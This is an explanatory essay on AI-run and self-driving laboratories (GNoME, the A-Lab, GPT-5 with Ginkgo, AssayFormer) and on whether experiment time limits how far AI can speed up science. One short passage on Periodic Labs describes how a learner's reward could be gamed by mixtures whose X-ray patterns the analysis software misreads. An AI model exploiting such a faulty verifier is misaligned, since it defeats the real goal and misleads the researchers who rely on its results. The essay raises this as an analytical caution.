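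If exactly one of eight candidate genes is the right one, an experiment that would give one result for four of them and a different result for the other four will rule out four candidates. Three experiments that each halve the remaining candidates will find the gene, whereas testing the genes one at a time could take seven. Real experiments seldom split the candidates so neatly, and some may have to be repeated because of noise.

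Adam's successor, Eve, worked on early drug discovery. It used earlier results to predict which compounds were worth testing next, instead of screening a whole library. *Genesis* (2024), by the same research group, reports that this approach did better than standard screening in an economic model. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, traces today's self-driving laboratories to Eve, and systems that test scientific hypotheses to Adam. King helped build both robots, so he is not a neutral historian, but the distinction is useful because Adam looked for the most informative experiments and Eve for the most promising compounds.

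### One loop of Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation, which accelerator operators use to tune their machines, combines the two aims. Suppose a chemist wants to know which of five furnace temperatures gives the highest yield of a material. Before any experiment, the statistical model expects a yield of 50 per cent at every temperature, with an uncertainty of 20 percentage points. It also assumes that similar temperatures give similar yields. For temperatures d degrees apart, the assumed correlation is

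exp(−d² / (2 × 100²))

This is 0.61 for temperatures 100 degrees apart and 0.14 for those 200 degrees apart. The first two experiments give 40 per cent at 600 °C and 60 per cent at 800 °C. To keep the arithmetic simple, the measurements have no noise.

**Predict.** The model combines the two readings with the assumed correlations to predict the yields at the other temperatures.

| Temperature | Predicted yield | Uncertainty | Sum |
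|---|---|---|---|
| 500 °C | 43 | 16 | 59 |
| 700 °C | 50 | 12 | 62 |
| 900 °C | 57 | 16 | 73 |

**Choose.** As with accelerators, the next setting to try is the one with the highest sum of prediction and uncertainty, here 900 °C.

**Run.** The chemist heats a sample to 900 °C and gets a disappointing 45 per cent.

The result lowers the predicted yield at very high temperatures but raises it at 700 °C from 50 to 54 per cent. If the yield falls steeply between 800 and 900 °C, a smooth curve is likely to be higher just below 800. The next experiment is therefore at 700 °C. If it gives 68 per cent, the search can continue in smaller steps around that temperature.

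Most laboratories have more than one setting to adjust, and six settings with ten levels each make a million combinations. But if the yield changes smoothly, a quadratic formula may describe it well near the best point. For six settings, this formula has 28 unknown numbers: a constant, six slopes, six curvatures and 15 interactions between pairs. A few dozen well-chosen experiments can be enough to estimate them. An RL program that kept a separate table entry for every combination would learn nothing about one from trying another, so it could need millions of trials. A neural network can generalise between combinations, but it may have millions of adjustable numbers.

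Reinforcement learning also has to produce a whole policy, which is harder. But the number of experiments Bayesian optimisation saves depends on its assumptions. If a material forms only in a narrow window around 740 °C, the model above may confidently predict a poor yield there, so that the optimiser never chooses to test it.

### What simulation left open in materials

Materials science has good simulations and simple experiments, so it is a useful test of how much simulations leave for experiments to settle. In November 2023 Google DeepMind announced GNoME, a system that proposed 2.2 million new crystal structures and listed about 380,000 of them as stable. GNoME learned by fast trial and error, using calculations instead of laboratory experiments. A neural network predicted each structure's energy, density functional theory checked the promising ones, and the results went back into the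 network's training.

In these calculations, a crystal counts as stable if no combination of competing compounds with the same overall composition has a lower energy. The calculation normally describes a perfectly ordered crystal at absolute zero. Knowing that a crystal is stable helps, but chemists still have to work out which powders to mix, how hot to make them and whether the reaction will finish within a day. The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri later examined GNoME's list and found little evidence of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful.

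The A-Lab, a laboratory at Berkeley, published its first results on the same day as GNoME. It attempted 58 compounds calculated to be stable or nearly stable, and reported making 41 of them in 17 days. Software proposed recipes based on the scientific literature, robots mixed and heated the powders, and other software identified the products from X-ray patterns. If a recipe failed, the system used what it had learned about the intermediate products to suggest another. Thirty-five of the 41 came from the literature-based recipes, and the other six needed this feedback.

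Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and other chemists disputed the results. They re-examined the X-ray patterns and concluded that the A-Lab hadn't made any new materials. Some of the products were already known, and the software had misidentified many others. A common problem was disorder. The calculations had placed two metals in a regular arrangement, but in the real product the metals were probably mixed at random over the same positions, as in known compounds. Gerbrand Ceder, who leads the A-Lab, defended it as a demonstration of autonomous synthesis and accepted that a person could analyse the patterns more carefully.

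The objection concerned the software that read the X-ray patterns, not the robots' ability to mix and heat powders. That software also verified the results. If such software wrongly reports that a target material has formed, the system learns that a failed recipe works. The objection affects how well such a laboratory can learn, as well as who can take credit for a new material.

In a later, more basic experiment at the A-Lab, Walters, McDermott and colleagues (2026, *The Precursor Genome*) tested all 1,035 possible pairs of 46 common starting materials. Robots weighed each pair of powders, mixed them with ethanol, dried the mixture and heated it for an hour. They then shook the product back into a powder and spent eight minutes taking its X-ray pattern. Software proposed which compounds were present, but this time people checked every identification. Two experts independently scored each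 analysis, and a third settled any disagreements.

The team set the furnace temperature using Tammann's rule, a century-old rule of thumb that a reaction begins at about two-thirds of the lower of the two materials' melting points, in kelvin. They ran all the pairs, including those that shouldn't react according to calculations, and kept the failures in the dataset. *Predicting solid-state reaction onset temperatures from high-throughput pairwise synthesis* (Walters, McDermott and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for the 1,000 pairs the team could analyse.

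| Result | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 36.7% |
| A starting material changed on its own, for example by decomposing | 38.0% |
| The two materials partly reacted with each other | 11.0% |
| The two materials reacted completely | 14.3% |

Calculations had found 69.3 per cent of the 1,035 reactions energetically favourable, but only 25.3 per cent of the analysed pairs reacted. The calculated energy alone barely predicted the temperature at which a reaction starts. Temperature better predicted whether a pair would react. Only 11 per cent of pairs reacted at 200 to 300 °C, compared with 70 per cent at 800 to 900 °C.

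These failures don't show that the energy calculations were wrong, because the calculations estimate whether a reaction can release energy, not how quickly the atoms will move. They can identify a possible reaction without identifying the conditions needed to make it happen. Many of the failed pairs might react if they were hotter or had more than an hour. The results also leave out 35 samples that had melted, fused or given poor data.

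Walters and colleagues then used the failures to improve on Tammann's rule. If a pair doesn't react at 500 °C, the reaction probably starts above that temperature, and if another sample of the same pair reacts at 800 °C, the reaction starts below 800 °C. Neither experiment measures the starting temperature, but a statistical model can learn to estimate it from many such limits. On 26 reactions with measured starting temperatures, which the team kept out of training, the model's average error was 88 °C, compared with 131 °C for Tammann's rule. The model used only three inputs: the lower of the two melting or decomposition temperatures, the ratio between the two, and the calculated energy. Adding 29 more inputs, devised with help from a language model, made no clear difference.

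The simulated energies were therefore useful in combination with other information. But the model also needed 866 results from the published literature, because the A-Lab's own thousand careful experiments were too few, or too similar, for this problem. When it learned only from those experiments, its average error was 180 °C, worse than the old rule's.

### Periodic Labs and the case for nature

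Periodic Labs, which launched in 2025 with $300 million, wants to use reinforcement learning to train language models on such experiments. Its founders are Liam Fedus, who helped create ChatGPT, and Ekin Dogus Cubuk, who helped lead the GNoME project. In an interview republished as The Cognitive Revolution's *Training an AI Scientist with Feedback from Reality*, Fedus says, "Nature is our RL environment." The model can still use simulations as tools, but when a simulation and an experiment disagree, the experiment determines the reward.

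The founders give three reasons why existing papers aren't enough. Published measurements can be very noisy, and one of their engineers found that reported values for a single property spanned many orders of magnitude. Researchers rarely publish negative results. And a model that only reads can't try something, see it fail and try again. The Precursor Genome supports the argument about negative results, since three-quarters of its reactions failed and its model could learn from them. A model trained only on successful recipes would have many examples of temperatures that are hot enough but few of temperatures that are too cold.

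Fedus distinguishes a valid negative result from one caused by sloppy work. The distinction matters in RL because both earn zero reward. It is useful to learn that two powders don't react at 600 °C, but if the robot spilled one of them, the model learns something false from the same reward.

Cubuk argues that physical measurements such as strength are hard to hack. King similarly writes that nature is honest, because it doesn't try to deceive the scientist. But a learner's reward comes through an instrument and software, and the A-Lab dispute shows how that software can be wrong. Training could favour mixtures whose X-ray patterns the software misreads, even without any attempt to deceive.

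Periodic Labs' model Neon, from September 2026, is built to read X-ray patterns. Developers can simulate millions of patterns from known crystal structures, but models trained on them often do worse on real patterns, which contain noise and traces of other compounds. A laboratory can produce real patterns for training, although someone still has to establish what each sample contains.

The company's ultimate goal is a material that superconducts at a higher temperature than any now known at ordinary pressure. Cubuk puts the current record at about 135 kelvin, or −138 °C. Finding such a material would be a clear success, but it would happen too rarely to be a good reward for everyday training. The founders expect to need many smaller achievements along the way, including automatic synthesis and measurement. Their plan is plausible, but the company is raising money to carry it out, and the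 plan is not evidence that training on experiments has already made a model a better scientist. *Building the agent-driven era of science with NVIDIA BioNeMo Agent Toolkit* includes another company's account of its own work, in which Lila says it already trains reasoning models on data from its autonomous laboratories.

### A yeast laboratory that tests hypotheses

Published studies of biological loops give a better idea of what works. *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge* (Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden that continues Adam's work on yeast. It starts with a database of about 60,000 facts about yeast genes, chemicals and traits. A logic program searches the facts for patterns, such as a group of genes whose loss makes cells sensitive to lithium. A statistical model then links the patterns to measured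 levels of amino acids.

This produced 1,933 hypotheses. For each of five amino acids, the system picked the hypothesis with the strongest statistical support or another high-ranking one. Language models then designed an experiment to test it and wrote the instructions for the robots. The robots grew the yeast with a harmful chemical, an added amino acid, or both. They also tested a second amino acid as a control, to see whether any nutrient would have had the same effect.

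The first hypothesis concerned arginine and caffeine. Caffeine alone reduced growth by 53.4 per cent, and arginine alone had a small effect. Together they reduced growth by more than expected from their separate effects, as the hypothesis implied. The control also made caffeine more harmful, but by less than arginine did.

Brunnsåker and colleagues assessed nine hypotheses. Two passed, one passed in part, and the others gave unclear results or the wrong effect. For example, the system predicted that glutamate would make cells more sensitive to formic acid. Glutamate instead made them more resistant, but the control increased resistance much more. All nine hypotheses were among the system's most strongly supported predictions, so the failures show how much it still needed experiments.

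The system examined the chemicals inside the cells from the failed formic acid experiment and proposed that a substance called aminoadipate would protect cells from the acid. The next experiment found partial protection, which nobody had reported before. The effect was modest, and formic acid and aminoadipate were each highly toxic on their own. The level of aminoadipate inside the cells also fell, although the system had predicted a rise, so the reason for the protection is unclear.

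The system checked the ninth hypothesis without a new experiment. Proline had already served as a control in the aminoadipate test, so the system looked up the stored results, found no sign of the predicted effect and gave the hypothesis a lower priority. A laboratory that keeps searchable records of its failures can sometimes query a database instead of running a trial that takes days.

### GPT-5 and cell-free protein production

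OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks ran a much larger loop to reduce the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in a mixture of DNA, nutrients and the contents of broken-up bacteria. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues asked the language model GPT-5 to find cheaper mixtures for producing a green fluorescent protein, which is easy to measure because it glows.

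GPT-5 designed experiments for plates with 384 small wells. A typical plate held 78 mixtures, each in four wells, plus reference samples. A program checked that each design was physically possible, and Ginkgo's robots then ran it. GPT-5 received the results before designing the next round.

| Round | Plates | Mixtures | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 146 | 7,502 | GPT-5 had no examples or results |
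| 1 | 32 | 1,656 | Results from round 0 |
| 2 | 64 | 3,586 | Extra ingredients, many suggested by GPT-5 |
| 3 | 48 | 3,211 | Internet access, analysis tools, a rival team's paper, more detailed data, and better DNA and cell extract |
| 4 | 62 | 4,244 | Results from round 3 |
| 5 | 128 | 7,809 | A different method of selecting designs |

The rounds add up to 480 plates over six months, although the paper elsewhere gives a total of more than 580. The best mixture cost $422 per gram of protein, 40 per cent less than the rival team's recipe at $698, and produced 27 per cent more protein per litre.

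Feedback probably contributed to this. Costs fell in rounds 1 and 2, before GPT-5 had access to the internet or the rival paper. But performance jumped in round 3, when the researchers changed several things at once, so the study doesn't show how much of the 40 per cent came from learning from results. To find out, researchers would have to run a second series in which GPT-5 received all the same help except the results of its own experiments.

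Results from the plates were also an imperfect guide to the final test, which used larger tubes with a better oxygen supply. The cheapest mixture produced 3.04 grams per litre in the tubes but only 0.29 in the plates' small wells. Of the six best mixtures that Smith and colleagues list, the one with the highest average in the wells came fifth in the tubes. Even a real experiment can have a gap much like the sim-to-real gap if its conditions differ from those that matter.

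GPT-5 made few impossible designs. Only two of the 480 plates had a fundamental error, and in one of them a mistake in converting units left the wells with nothing but glucose and ribose. But when the researchers tried one of the best mixtures on 12 other proteins, only six appeared clearly in a standard laboratory test. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that the result covers one protein and one production system.

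### Do language models learn from the results?

A language model can choose good experiments without learning from their results, because it has already learned a lot of biology and chemistry in training. In 2025 Rushil Gupta, Jason Hartford and Bang Liu tested for this by giving language models randomly shuffled results. The shuffling should have worsened a model's later choices if it was using the feedback, but it made no difference. Conventional methods such as Bayesian optimisation also did better than the language models.

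Later studies have found gains from feedback. In *Biology-in-the-loop*, Edwards, De Brouwer and colleagues (2026) consider the evidence conflicting and the question open. The studies may disagree partly because they used different models and tasks. A newer model may also be better at interpreting a long table of results, and feedback can add little if the model's first guesses are already good.

Edwards and colleagues at the drug company Genentech trained models specifically to use feedback. They collected 1,389 past experiments in which biologists had switched genes off or otherwise changed their activity to see which ones affected a trait. In each of ten rounds, a model could choose 100 genes and then see which of them had an effect. Because the experiments had already been done, a computer could reveal the results immediately.

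Their main model, AssayFormer, first learned to predict hidden results from partial ones. It then trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for finding more genes that had an effect than a version without the earlier results. This is a clever way to reward the use of feedback, since general knowledge alone earns nothing extra. In one example, AssayFormer had the results for 300 genes, 24 of which had an effect. Its next 100 choices included 11 more such genes, compared with seven when the researchers hid the results.

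The best system used a language model to choose which genes to test in the first three rounds and AssayFormer in the other seven. On 20 newer experiments that it hadn't trained on, it found 27.7 per cent of the relevant genes after testing about 5 per cent of the candidates, 5.67 times as many as random choices would find. The language model's general knowledge was most useful at the start, when there were few results to learn from.

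GPT-5 received results as text, and its weights (the numbers that determine how it responds) stayed the same throughout the project. Anything it learned about protein production would be missing from a new conversation unless somebody supplied the notes. AssayFormer's training, by contrast, changed its weights, so it could apply a better strategy to an experiment it had never seen. Edwards and colleagues also trained a language model with 27 billion parameters this way, as a first demonstration. But all this training used records of old experiments, so it doesn't show that a laboratory could run enough new ones to train a large model from scratch.

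Storing notes from earlier experiments takes fewer resources than retraining a model. *LabEvolver* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gave a laboratory robot a memory of its earlier attempts without changing the language model that controlled it. One task was to adjust a solution's acidity to about pH 5. After a successful attempt, the system could record that a solution starting at pH 7.74 needs about 8 grams of acid before the next measurement. Such notes cut the time for the task by 48.2 per cent. They help most when a new task resembles an old one, but the system still has to find the right note and apply it correctly.

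### Breakdowns, people and safety

Laboratories called "self-driving" usually still need a good deal of human work. At Chalmers, people prepared solutions, sometimes carried plates between machines, and moved files between computers that weren't connected. Ginkgo's staff wrote the robots' procedures and prepared and loaded the ingredients. In the early rounds, measurements of identical mixtures often varied by more than 40 per cent. GPT-5 noted the problem, but people solved it by changing the stock solutions, for example to stop ingredients from settling out. The typical variation then fell to 17 per cent.

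Robots also restrict what a laboratory can study. The A-Lab team dropped six starting materials because they absorbed too much water from the air or were unsafe to handle. The robots couldn't process 26 samples that didn't come out of the furnace as powder. If a learner receives no reward for such samples, it may come to avoid materials that are hard for its robots to handle, including some that a chemist could study easily.

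Better robots can shorten the time spent handling samples, but not the experiment itself. At the A-Lab's standard settings, heating a sample to 1,100 °C and holding it there takes about six hours, and the sample then has to cool. Ginkgo's protein mixtures usually needed 20 hours, or up to 30 when the laboratory was busy.

Safety also limits exploration, because a laboratory can't let a learner mix chemicals at random the way a game-playing program can try random moves. LabEvolver therefore checks that each action is fully specified, makes sense at that stage and is physically possible before the robot performs it. For example, the checks would stop the robot from picking up the pH meter while it was still holding a test tube. They blocked 60 per cent fewer actions when the system had its stored notes.

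Such rules cover only the dangers that somebody has thought of. At Chalmers, people still reviewed the proposed experiments for safety, and Brunnsåker and colleagues say that ways to automate this review are still being actively developed. OpenAI warns that a model able to improve laboratory procedures may have implications for biosecurity, since the same skill could help someone make something harmful. Checking whether the robot can carry out an experiment isn't enough to guard against this risk, because a dangerous experiment may be easy to run.

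## Does simulator availability decide which research is automated first?

The argument that simulators decide the order has four premises:

1. To improve quickly, an AI system needs a very large number of scored attempts.
2. Only an accurate simulator or a cheap verifier can supply that many.
3. Mathematics and programming have one or both of these, while most of biology and experimental physics have neither.
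4. Skill gained in mathematics and programming doesn't carry over well enough to replace trials in biology and physics.

If all four are true, AI will automate research in mathematics and programming first. Fang, Zitnik and colleagues (2026) contrast these fields with biomedicine in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*. They write that in mathematics and program search, a computer can check a candidate solution at almost no cost, and methods that generate and score huge numbers of candidates have improved bounds on problems open for decades. They describe biomedical tests as "slow, costly, and partially informative".

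A test that is sometimes wrong gives much less information than its accuracy may suggest. If both answers to a yes-or-no question are equally likely beforehand, a test that is always right gives one bit of information. A test that is right 90 per cent of the time gives 0.53 bits, and one that is right 70 per cent of the time gives only 0.12. A biologist would need at least eight results from the 70 per cent test to learn as much as from one perfect test.

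"Automated" can also mean either that AI does most of the work in a field or that the field produces results sooner. A robot laboratory could run for a year without human help and still be no faster than a human team, because the cells it studies grow at the same speed.

### Datasets in place of trials

AlphaFold is the best-known evidence against the first premise, since it learned from an archive and ran no trials. In *AI teaches a bitter biology lesson*, the journalist Reed Albergotti (2026) expects much of biology to advance by learning from collected data too. He reports that a new generation of drugs, soon to reach the market, came from brute-force analysis of massive datasets instead of elegant hypotheses. New instruments can measure thousands of proteins in human blood, and he thinks computers will find useful patterns in such data whether or not anyone understands them.

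The research engineer Melissa Du is more cautious in *The Scientist and the Simulator*. She calls language models "scientists" because they read, reason and propose experiments, and she uses "simulators" for models that learn to predict one part of the physical world. Learned simulators of weather, proteins and crystals have had great successes, but in her view all of them built on earlier scientific knowledge rather than on raw observation alone.

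Du doubts that biologists know which data to collect. A typical human cell contains about 10 billion protein molecules, with between 130,000 and 650,000 kinds of interaction among them, and the identity of each molecule can matter. Patterns in blood can also mislead. If patients with a disease have high levels of a protein, those levels may be a cause of the disease or an effect of it. Blocking the protein helps only if it is a cause, and researchers usually have to try blocking it to find out.

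Albergotti's forecast ends with automated laboratories running experiments around the clock, so he doesn't expect trials to disappear either. A large dataset can replace new trials when past trials already cover the question, as they did for protein structure. They usually don't cover the effect of an untested drug on a particular patient.

### Is physics as easy to practise as mathematics?

In *Taking the Bitter Lesson Seriously* (2025), Rohan Pandey, a researcher at Periodic Labs, disputes the line between the two groups of subjects: "Verifiability makes physics as hill-climbable as math or coding." By hill-climbing he means improving step by step towards a higher score. In his example, a language model that has read a lot of physics proposes new superconductors. Its reward is the critical temperature, below which the material conducts electricity without resistance. A simulation gives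 quick feedback on each proposal, or robots make the material and measure it.

Pandey is right that nature can supply an objective score, but his comparison leaves out how long it takes to get one. Robots that made and measured 1,000 new materials a day would need more than 14 years to collect as many scores as DeepSeek-R1-Zero did in its training. Simulations would produce scores sooner, but as GNoME's crystals showed, calculations can leave much to be settled in the laboratory.

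He also thinks physical limits constrain AI research more than it seems. He writes that anyone who lets a few agents run training experiments will soon run out of processors, so he wants AI to work on better materials for computing and energy. The table shows how long 100 rounds take if each has to wait for the one before. The times come from earlier examples, except for two assumed values: ten seconds for a proof check and three years for a drug trial.

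| One round | Time per round | 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing two settings of a quantum processor | 5 seconds | 8 minutes |
| Checking a formal proof | 10 seconds | 17 minutes |
| Making protein in a cell-free mixture | 20 hours | 83 days |
| Training a small language model on one processor | 45 hours | 188 days |
| Running a long drug trial | 3 years | 300 years |

The fastest of these experiments is in physics, and a biology experiment is faster than an AI one. The research subject is therefore a poor guide to how fast a system can learn by trial and error. But a company can speed up a training run by splitting it across many processors, whereas buying 20 incubators doesn't shorten a 20-hour incubation.

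### Getting more from each experiment

A better scientist may need fewer trials. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, rests much of his optimism about biology on this. In October 2024 Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, asked how much extra intelligence would help with different tasks, and named five things that limit it:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals take time to grow, and many experiments depend on the results of earlier ones.
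- **Missing data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- **Complexity.** Even a very capable AI could predict a chaotic system only slightly further ahead than people can.
- **Human constraints.** Laws, habits and the duty not to harm anyone rule out some shortcuts.
- **Physical laws.** No amount of intelligence will make a signal travel faster than light.

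Even so, he guesses that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years. He estimates that about one major discovery a year accounts for more than half of progress in biology. Many of these are tools, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill more than luck. Some could also have come much earlier. Biologists had known since the 1980s that bacteria contain CRISPR, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

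The history of CRISPR suggests that good ideas were scarce. But the right idea is easier to recognise afterwards, and nobody knows how many equally promising ideas would have failed in the laboratory.

Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) gives two more direct examples, both involving its AI agent Co-Scientist. The microbiologist José Penadés and his team had spent most of a decade working out how some bacteria spread resistance to antibiotics. Before they published the answer, Penadés described the problem to Co-Scientist, and two days later it returned five hypotheses, with the team's answer ranked first. Having that hypothesis at the start might have saved the team years, but Penadés knew it was right only because they had done the experiments.

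In the other example, Gary Peltz at Stanford wanted to find existing drugs that could treat liver scarring. He chose two and Co-Scientist chose three. In tests on human liver cells, neither of his worked and two of Co-Scientist's did. The result is encouraging, but the sample is very small. If all five drugs had been equally likely to work, the two that worked would both have been among Co-Scientist's three 30 per cent of the time.

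Planning also has a limit. As with Adam's candidate genes, a yes-or-no experiment can at best halve a list of equally plausible explanations, so even a perfect planner needs about ten experiments to find the right one among 1,000. Reading the literature first can shorten the list, but this helps only if the right explanation stays on it. An instrument that measures thousands of genes at once can rule out far more explanations per experiment, so better measurement can help as much as better reasoning.

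Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* disputes some people's expectation that a superintelligent AI will need fewer measurements and simulate the rest. Even Amodei, who expects biology to speed up tenfold, is very sceptical of a hundredfold speedup, because researchers must repeat some experiments and hardware designs a minimum number of times to learn what they can't deduce.

### Can skill move from checkable tasks to the rest?

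In Dwarkesh Patel's February 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei said he was 90 per cent confident that within ten years AI would amount to what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center". Part of his remaining doubt concerned tasks that are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars or making a discovery like CRISPR. Patel replied that this emphasis on verification suggested he didn't believe the models generalise. Amodei answered, "We already see substantial generalization from things that verify to things that don't."

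He compared reinforcement learning with the early history of language models. GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of stories and did poorly on other kinds of text. GPT-2 learned from a wide range of web pages and began to handle tasks it had not been trained on. Developers started reinforcement learning with mathematics competitions, then added programming and many other tasks, and he expects the wider range to have the same effect.

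*On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, a commentary on the interview, mostly agrees, but adds that a model's skills tend to work less well outside the tasks it trained on. It also argues that more work can be verified than people think if one counts the parts of a task separately. Nobody can quickly check whether a new drug will extend lives, but a computer can check the dose calculation and much of the statistical code.

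OpenAI's protein designs are good evidence that general models can transfer skill to biology, but the designs still needed laboratory tests. This kind of transfer doesn't refute the fourth premise, because a model can be better than any person at designing experiments and still be unable to predict the results.

But transfer weakens the conclusion that biology must wait. If one model can read papers, write code and analyse data in every field, AI can take over those parts of biology at about the same time as it does in mathematics. Fortune's *Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (2026) reports that scientists at these institutes already use Claude agents for analysis, annotation and coordination, which can otherwise make a project take years.

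### Making experiments faster

In *Levers for Biological Progress*, Niko McCarty, a founding editor of Asimov Press, responds to Amodei's essay with proposals for the laboratory. McCarty argues that many of biology's bottlenecks are biophysical rather than computational, and that researchers can reduce some of them with or without AI.

One slow step is cloning, in which biologists copy a piece of DNA and insert it into living cells. Almost every project in molecular biology needs it, and it takes up to a week, partly because biologists have to wait for *E. coli* bacteria to multiply. *E. coli* divides about every 20 minutes, while *Vibrio natriegens*, a salt marsh bacterium, divides every 9.4 minutes. McCarty thinks faster cells, or methods without cells, could save a day or two. Cutting the step from seven days to five would make it 1.4 times as fast. Experiments on human cells would still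 be slow, because those cells divide only about once a day.

Cheaper materials would allow more trials. The price of making one letter of DNA fell from about $20 in 2000 to about $0.10, but has hardly fallen since 2020. At that price, the DNA for a protein of 1,000 amino acids costs about $300. If the price fell another hundredfold, as McCarty hopes, a laboratory with $30,000 could order 10,000 of these genes instead of 100.

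He also wants measurements that leave cells alive. Researchers can already draw a tiny sample from a living cell, and they have engineered cells to release some of their RNA in protective particles. Both methods let biologists follow the same cell over time, which would give a learned simulator much better evidence about what a treatment changes.

Robots will not remove every delay. McCarty quotes the biologist Sam Rodriques, whose lab took six months to find out why one project kept failing. A chemical was leaking from a rubber gasket and interfering with an enzyme. A robot would find such a fault only if it noticed an oily film that nobody had told it to look for.

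Much of the wait for experimental data comes from logistics and approvals rather than biology. Capable, a San Francisco start-up, announced a laboratory that can go from an AI drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. Blekhman points out in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* that AI drug design is only one of the platform's six parts. The company also built its own animal facility, got its protocols approved in advance, and kept veterinarians on standby.

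Running more experiments at once helps a whole field more than it helps one project. Amodei notes that many major discoveries don't depend on one another, so different groups can work towards them in parallel. If a hundred projects each need five one-year rounds of experiments, a hundred teams can finish them all in five years, but no project will be finished sooner. Sharing data may reduce the number of rounds. According to ICML's *Lab-in-the-Loop for Drug R&D with AI*, each set of experiments at the drug company Genentech improves models that all the company's projects use.

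### The bottleneck arithmetic

Suppose a project takes ten months, seven of them spent on experiments. If AI did everything else instantly, the project would still take seven months, so it would be 10/7, or about 1.43, times as fast. More generally,

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f)/k + f × r)

Here f is the share of the project's time spent on experiments, k is how many times faster everything else becomes, and r is the fraction of the original experiment time that remains. The formula is a version of Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to calculate how much a faster part speeds up a whole system. In the table, everything except the experiments is assumed to take no time.

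| Share of time spent on experiments | Same experiments | Half the experiment time | A tenth of the experiment time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 times | 20 times | 100 times |
| 30% | 3.3 | 6.7 | 33 |
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 20 |
| 70% | 1.43 | 2.9 | 14 |
| 90% | 1.11 | 2.2 | 11 |

In the project where experiments take 70 per cent of the time, halving experiment time alone makes the project 1.54 times as fast, a bigger gain than making all the other work instant. Even if all the other work were instant, a tenfold speed-up would require cutting experiment time to a seventh. Amodei's forecast is therefore possible only if AI also reduces experiment time, which he expects it to do by finding better methods. Dropping experiments that would have run in parallel doesn't shorten the project, though it saves money.

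Nobody has a reliable figure for f across biology, and any estimate depends on which tasks are counted. Blekhman supposes that reading the literature and forming hypotheses take 5 per cent of a project's time. Making those tasks 100 times as fast would save just under 5 per cent of that time. But AI can also help with analysis, paperwork and planning, so his example understates how much time it might save.

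The economist Benjamin Jones calculates a higher limit in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) by accounting for money as well as time. He considers a field that spends a third of its budget on machines, materials and buildings. If everything in that third became infinitely productive, progress would be 2.25 times as fast. Removing a third of the work gives a factor of 1.5, and spending the freed money on the remaining work gives another factor of 1.5. If AI could make only half of that third infinitely productive, progress would be 1.2 × 1.2, or 1.44, times as fast.

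Having AI do more of the researchers' own tasks raises the limit much further. If AI also did a quarter of those tasks, again with infinite productivity, the limit would be 4 times. If it did 90 per cent of them, the limit would be 225 times. Jones therefore thinks that the number of tasks AI can do usually matters more than how well it does a few. He expects very large gains in pure mathematics and software design, and possibly modest ones in drug development and particle physics, where experiments make up more of the work.

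These figures assume that the slowest tasks largely determine the pace, as in Amdahl's law. Jones cites an earlier study of hundreds of fields in which the typical bottleneck was about that strong, but the study measured differences between people, not machines. His model also assumes that money can speed up the remaining work. That is reasonable when the work needs more analysts or microscopes, but not when it requires waiting for a mouse to age.

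These shares could change. Amodei expects AI to find ways around many of its limits, for example by replacing an animal experiment with one on cells. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei — Machines of Loving Grace* goes further and questions how anyone could be confident that most of these bottlenecks are unavoidable. That is a fair objection to treating 1.43 as a permanent ceiling, but someone still has to find each new method and run experiments to show that it gives the same answers as the old one.

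### Order and money

Within each subject, some tasks will probably be automated well before others. In physics, AI can speed up calculations long before it speeds up the building of a particle accelerator. Biologists can choose a protein's shape mostly on a computer, but finding out what the protein does to a patient still mostly requires waiting. Even AI research may slow down once agents produce more ideas than the available processors can test.

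The same reasoning helps show where to spend money. Suppose experiments took 70 per cent of a project's time before AI made everything else ten times as fast. The project is now 1.37 times as fast. Infinitely capable AI would raise that only to 1.43, but doubling the speed of the experiments would raise it to 2.6. In mathematics, by contrast, more computing power or a better model can still make a large difference.

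Du complains that investors concentrate on language models and neglect specialised simulators and automated laboratories. She wrote that nobody should expect Anthropic to solve diseases unless it starts building protein-folding models. The division between language-model companies and specialised science companies is already less clear. OpenAI's general models now design proteins, and SynBioBeta's *Anthropic Is Hiring Biologists, Building Wet Labs, and Betting Big* (2026) reports that Anthropic is moving into laboratory work.

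Google DeepMind wants governments to help too, by opening public laboratories to researchers who need to test AI-generated ideas and by paying for automated laboratories. The US National Science Foundation has put $100 million towards a national network of such facilities. Google DeepMind has a commercial interest in this because its agents produce many of the ideas, but the arithmetic supports its request.

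Faster grant decisions are some of the cheapest improvements, and they need no new equipment. Blekhman says a successful grant application takes 12 to 18 months from submission to award. A decision within four weeks would save most projects about a year, more than faster analysis of the results could save in many of them.

### From coding to medicine

Progress in medicine may not keep pace with the yearly improvement in coding agents. The next table shows why by comparing two projects that get the same AI, but where experiments took 5 per cent of the time in one and 70 per cent in the other.

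| Speed of everything except experiments | Project with 5% experiments | Project with 70% experiments |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.9 times | 1.18 times |
| 8 times | 5.9 | 1.36 |
| 32 times | 12.5 | 1.41 |
| 1,024 times | 19.6 | 1.43 |

The second project gets most of its benefit from AI early, and after that even enormous improvements in AI make little noticeable difference to it. A forecast for medicine therefore needs a separate estimate of how experiments will change.

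Amodei and the geneticist Ruxandra Teslo disagree about clinical trials. Amodei argues that they are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect the benefit. Covid vaccines worked very well and won approval in nine months. In the interview with Patel, he speculated that better drugs could bring trials down to about a year. Teslo replies in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* that he confuses a trial's chance of success with the time it takes.

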